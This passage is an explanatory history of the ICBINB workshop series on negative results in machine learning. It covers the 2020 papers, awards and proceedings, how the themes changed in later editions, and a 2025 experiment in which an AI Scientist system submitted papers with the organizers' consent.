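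- Best Poster Awards, for research quality and looks: Jovana Mitrovic and colleagues for "Less can be more in contrastive learning", and Seungjae Jung and colleagues for "A Worrying Analysis of Probabilistic Time-series Models for Sales Forecasting".

The call's first track was for papers reporting that their authors' own new method had failed, but none of the four paper awards went to such a paper. About 11 of the 18 contributed talks and spotlights instead examined existing methods, common assumptions or natural extensions of them, judging by the abstracts that Forde and colleagues published. Erik Jones reported that letting a classifier abstain when it is unsure can raise average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups of people. Yannick Rudolph found that a popular probabilistic component brought no statistically significant improvement to models that predict how several agents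 move, once the network had a suitable structure. Such work is useful, but Karl and colleagues later described it as easier to publish elsewhere.

About five of the 18 reported disappointing results from something the authors had built, combined or applied in a new way. Emilio Jorge's new framework for Bayesian reinforcement learning matched the best existing methods, but its advantage was smaller than expected, especially given the extra computation. Ricky Chen's self-tuning training algorithm was proven to converge on a simple problem, but in deep learning it only matched well-tuned standard algorithms. Siwen Yan combined two techniques for reducing bias and saw no significant improvement on three datasets. Ângelo Lovatto trained a model of the environment to be accurate where accuracy matters most for the task, and often did worse than with plain maximum likelihood, which also needed less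 computation. Maurice Frank tried to separate mixed audio signals using distributions learned by deep generative models.

The remaining two seem to fit neither track. Fan Bao presented new estimates for training a class of models whose likelihoods are hard to compute, and the abstract mentions no failure or surprise. Huang's prize-winning paper used pictures to build intuition about why neural networks do well on new data, a success that theory has struggled to explain. The accepted papers also went beyond the workshop's focus on probabilistic methods, with one on saliency maps in deep reinforcement learning and one on pitfalls in the research process generally.

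Of the five disappointments, Frank's abstract comes closest to the kind of explanation the organizers preferred. It says the learned distributions were either extremely peaked or too smooth to distinguish one source from another. Yan's abstract gives no reason for the disappointment.

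## How was the first edition received, and what came of it?

The workshop's most tangible product is volume 137 of PMLR, *"I Can't Believe It's Not Better!" at NeurIPS Workshops* (2020). The four organizers edited the volume, which contains 16 of the 34 papers on ICBINB's list of accepted work. Those 16 fill 157 pages. PMLR gives the publication date as 8 February 2020, which must be a mistake because the workshop took place ten months later.

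The volume includes only three of the six prize papers, by Huang and colleagues, Mitrovic and colleagues, and Jung and colleagues. It omits the paper by Cai and colleagues and both winners of the prize for surprise (Le Lan and Dinh, and Madhushani and Leonard). The organizers don't appear to have explained the selection.

Papers about their authors' own disappointments won none of the main prizes, but the volume includes all five that were presented as talks or spotlights. It includes only five of the other 13 talks and spotlights.

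The remaining six papers in the volume appeared at the workshop only as posters. One of them, by Sachin Kumar and Yulia Tsvetkov, describes another method that fell short. Most text generators learn by maximum likelihood, which trains them to give high probability to real text. Kumar and Tsvetkov instead trained a generator to fool a second network, which was trained to distinguish generated text from real text. Words are discrete, so the second network's feedback cannot pass back through the choice of a word. They therefore had the generator produce a sequence of numerical vectors instead of words. Their method trained more stably and performed better than earlier methods of its kind, but it still did worse than maximum likelihood.

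Two other groups used their posters to question common practice. Jung and colleagues found that linear regression and a simple neural network predicted sales with smaller errors than three prominent probabilistic models. Mitrovic and colleagues studied contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell matching examples from non-matching ones. They found that adding non-matching examples while keeping the batch size fixed made performance worse, although researchers had believed that more were better.

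### What people said about it

There is much less evidence of what participants thought. No submission or attendance figures for 2020 seem to be public, so the acceptance rate is unknown. The poster numbers run to 38 with four gaps, but they don't show how many papers the organizers rejected. The workshop's site has a menu entry for feedback, but no participant's comments or account of the day appear to have circulated. AIhub's *What's happening at #NeurIPS this week?* (2020), published five days before the workshop, lists its title among dozens of others without comment.

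Few one-day workshops get reviews, so the lack of reviews is not a sign that the first edition failed. The clearest independent comment came in 2024, when Karl and colleagues called ICBINB a good first step, though they were judging the series rather than the first edition. They also noted that an online journal for negative results in machine learning and language processing had seen little activity in recent years, while ICBINB was still running.

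A 2025 proposal by Schaeffer and colleagues for a conference track for refutations and critiques is a less encouraging example. They discussed earlier efforts that the track would complement, including the reproducibility challenges, the Retrospectives workshops, a journal that certifies reproductions, and similar projects in economics and psychology. They left out ICBINB, even though Forde was a co-author. Their main concern was correcting published papers, which only part of ICBINB's call addressed, but its "Questioning default practices" track would have been an obvious precedent.

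### Where the papers went next

The organizers said on ICBINB's mission page that they wanted to rescue insights from "the graveyard of forgotten papers". At least four of the accepted papers, none of them in the PMLR volume, found a place elsewhere:

- Le Lan and Dinh published theirs in the journal *Entropy* in 2021 under the same title.
- Erik Jones and colleagues presented *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) at the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), again with the title unchanged.
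- Vincent Fortuin and colleagues kept their title too. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021), about the prior distributions that modellers choose for a network's weights, went online two months after the workshop and appeared at ICLR in 2022.
- Cai and colleagues published their longer study, on ordinary posteriors, at the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning under its own title.

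There is little reason to think the workshop rescued these papers. Cai and colleagues had posted their longer study online in July 2020, and Jones and colleagues had posted theirs in October, both before the workshop. Of these papers, Fortuin's is the most likely to have benefited from the workshop discussions, but its acknowledgments don't mention the workshop. They list five named colleagues and some anonymous reviewers who gave comments.

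These four papers are also a poor test of the organizers' fear. Each had a talk or a spotlight and two won prizes, so they were probably among the strongest of the 34. They also report the more publishable kind of negative result, about methods or assumptions already in use. Jones and colleagues had constructive results too, finding that letting a classifier abstain can still work well if the classifier is already equally accurate for every group, and giving a theory of when abstaining helps or harms.

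A better test would be what happened to the authors' own failed methods. The PMLR volume gives the five that got a talk or spotlight, and Kumar and Tsvetkov's, a permanent record that other researchers can cite, but they may not read it. Schaeffer and colleagues point to a critique in *Distill*, a respected online journal, that has received only 2% as many citations as the paper it criticized.

### The organizers' response in 2021

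The organizers ran a second workshop a year later, on 13 December 2021, again online. In the call for ICBINB's *I (Still) Can't Believe It's Not Better! Workshop* (2021), they said that a concept of beauty had emerged from the 2020 discussions and that they wanted to explore it. This is their only direct statement about what those discussions produced. Beauty became the main theme in 2021, though their first announcement had already opened with a researcher falling in love with "a beautiful idea".

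The organizers distinguished an idea's intrinsic value, such as elegance or simplicity, from its extrinsic value, or what it achieves in use. They cited neural networks as a beautiful idea that did not outperform its rivals at first. They invited authors to submit ideas that were "stuck", argue for their intrinsic value and suggest why they did not work yet. In 2020 the organizers had listed saving other researchers' time as one benefit of reporting failures, which implies that some ideas should be dropped. The new call put more emphasis on continuing to work on promising ideas.

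That approach risks encouraging wishful thinking. Neural networks are a memorable example because they eventually succeeded, and researchers tend to forget the elegant ideas that never did. The organizers partly guarded against this by asking that stuck papers include a rigorous analysis and a self-critique. They also continued to invite criticism of evaluation metrics and default practices.

The organizers widened the scope from probabilistic machine learning to the whole field. Their new call gave examples of tension between the two kinds of value in deep learning, privacy, fairness and causal inference, as well as in probabilistic modelling, where a simple model may predict less well than a complicated one. They had therefore abandoned their original argument for a single community with a shared language after one year. They did not say why, although the 2020 programme had already included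 several papers with little connection to probabilistic methods.

Several participants from 2020 took on larger roles. Stephanie Hyland, who had moderated a breakout, became the fifth organizer. Tamara Broderick, a panellist who had co-written two accepted papers, joined the advisory board with Max Welling, who had given the opening talk. Mihaela Rosca, who had a paper in the first PMLR volume, was an invited speaker. Their return suggests they thought the first workshop worthwhile, but the organizers chose whom to invite, so it is weak evidence of what the rest of the audience thought.

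### Later editions

Each later edition has had a new theme. At NeurIPS 2022, ICBINB (2022) asked authors to state a hypothesis about deep learning, refute it by experiment and, ideally, find out why it was wrong. The 2023 edition was about the failures of foundation models, the very large models behind tools such as ChatGPT, and ICBINB's *Call for Papers* (2023) described the purpose of the series as "slow science" that resists "leaderboard-ism". The workshop then moved to ICLR, where the theme of ICBINB (2025) was why deep learning disappoints in real applications. The 2026 edition, on where large language models need to improve, took place on 27 April, according to ICLR's official programme. NeurIPS's *I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB)* (2026) lists another workshop, scheduled for 11 December 2026 and subtitled "Failure Modes of AI in Biology". The series has kept both kinds of paper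 from the original call. For the ICLR workshop, ICBINB (2026) invited promising but unsuccessful attempts to overcome a limitation, as well as well-supported findings that challenge prevailing assumptions. It has dropped the probabilistic focus and the founders' argument that separating a model from its inference makes failures easier to trace.

The founders gradually handed the series over. Three of them were among the nine editors of PMLR's 2022 proceedings. Ruiz was the only founder among the 13 editors of the 2023 volume, though Schein sat on that year's panel, and none of the four edited the 2025 volume. Many of their successors had contributed to the workshop. Javier Antorán, Arno Blaas, Ian Mason and David Rohde had papers in the 2021 proceedings and co-edited the 2022 volume, and Fortuin, who gave a spotlight talk in 2020, co-edited the 2023 volume. Gabriel Loaiza-Ganem, a co-author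 of one of the 2020 talks, has papers in the 2021, 2022 and 2025 volumes.

By 2022 there was also a monthly seminar, and the group held a half-hour meet-up at that year's conference to collect feedback and recruit members. This continued volunteer work is probably the best available evidence that the first workshop met a need, but it comes from a small, committed group. The proceedings have not grown, with 16 papers in 2020, 14 in 2021, seven in 2022 and 14 in 2025.

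The 2025 edition received 43 submissions. It is the only edition for which the number is known, and the figure is public because of an experiment. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI Scientist-v2* that three of the 43 were produced by an AI system that develops an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. People chose which of the system's ideas to pursue and which finished manuscripts to submit, but did not edit the manuscripts. The workshop's organizers had agreed to the test, and reviewers knew that some submissions might be machine-written. One of the three scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the researchers withdrew it as arranged beforehand. The experiment was the subject of a report in *Nature* by Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) and was covered in *Scientific American*. It seems to have brought the workshop more attention than anything else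 in its history.

The accepted paper reported a negative result. The system had penalized abrupt changes in a neural network's internal representation from one symbol to the next, but this did not significantly help the network handle new arithmetic expressions. Reviewers praised the analysis but asked for a better justification of the method and tests on other kinds of network and data. When Yamada and colleagues examined the code, they found that the training and test sets overlapped by about 57%, a problem not among the reviewers' reported criticisms.

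An overlap like that could hide a real improvement. If 57% of the test expressions were also in the training set, and the penalty raised accuracy only on new expressions, by 10 percentage points, overall accuracy would rise by 4.3 points.
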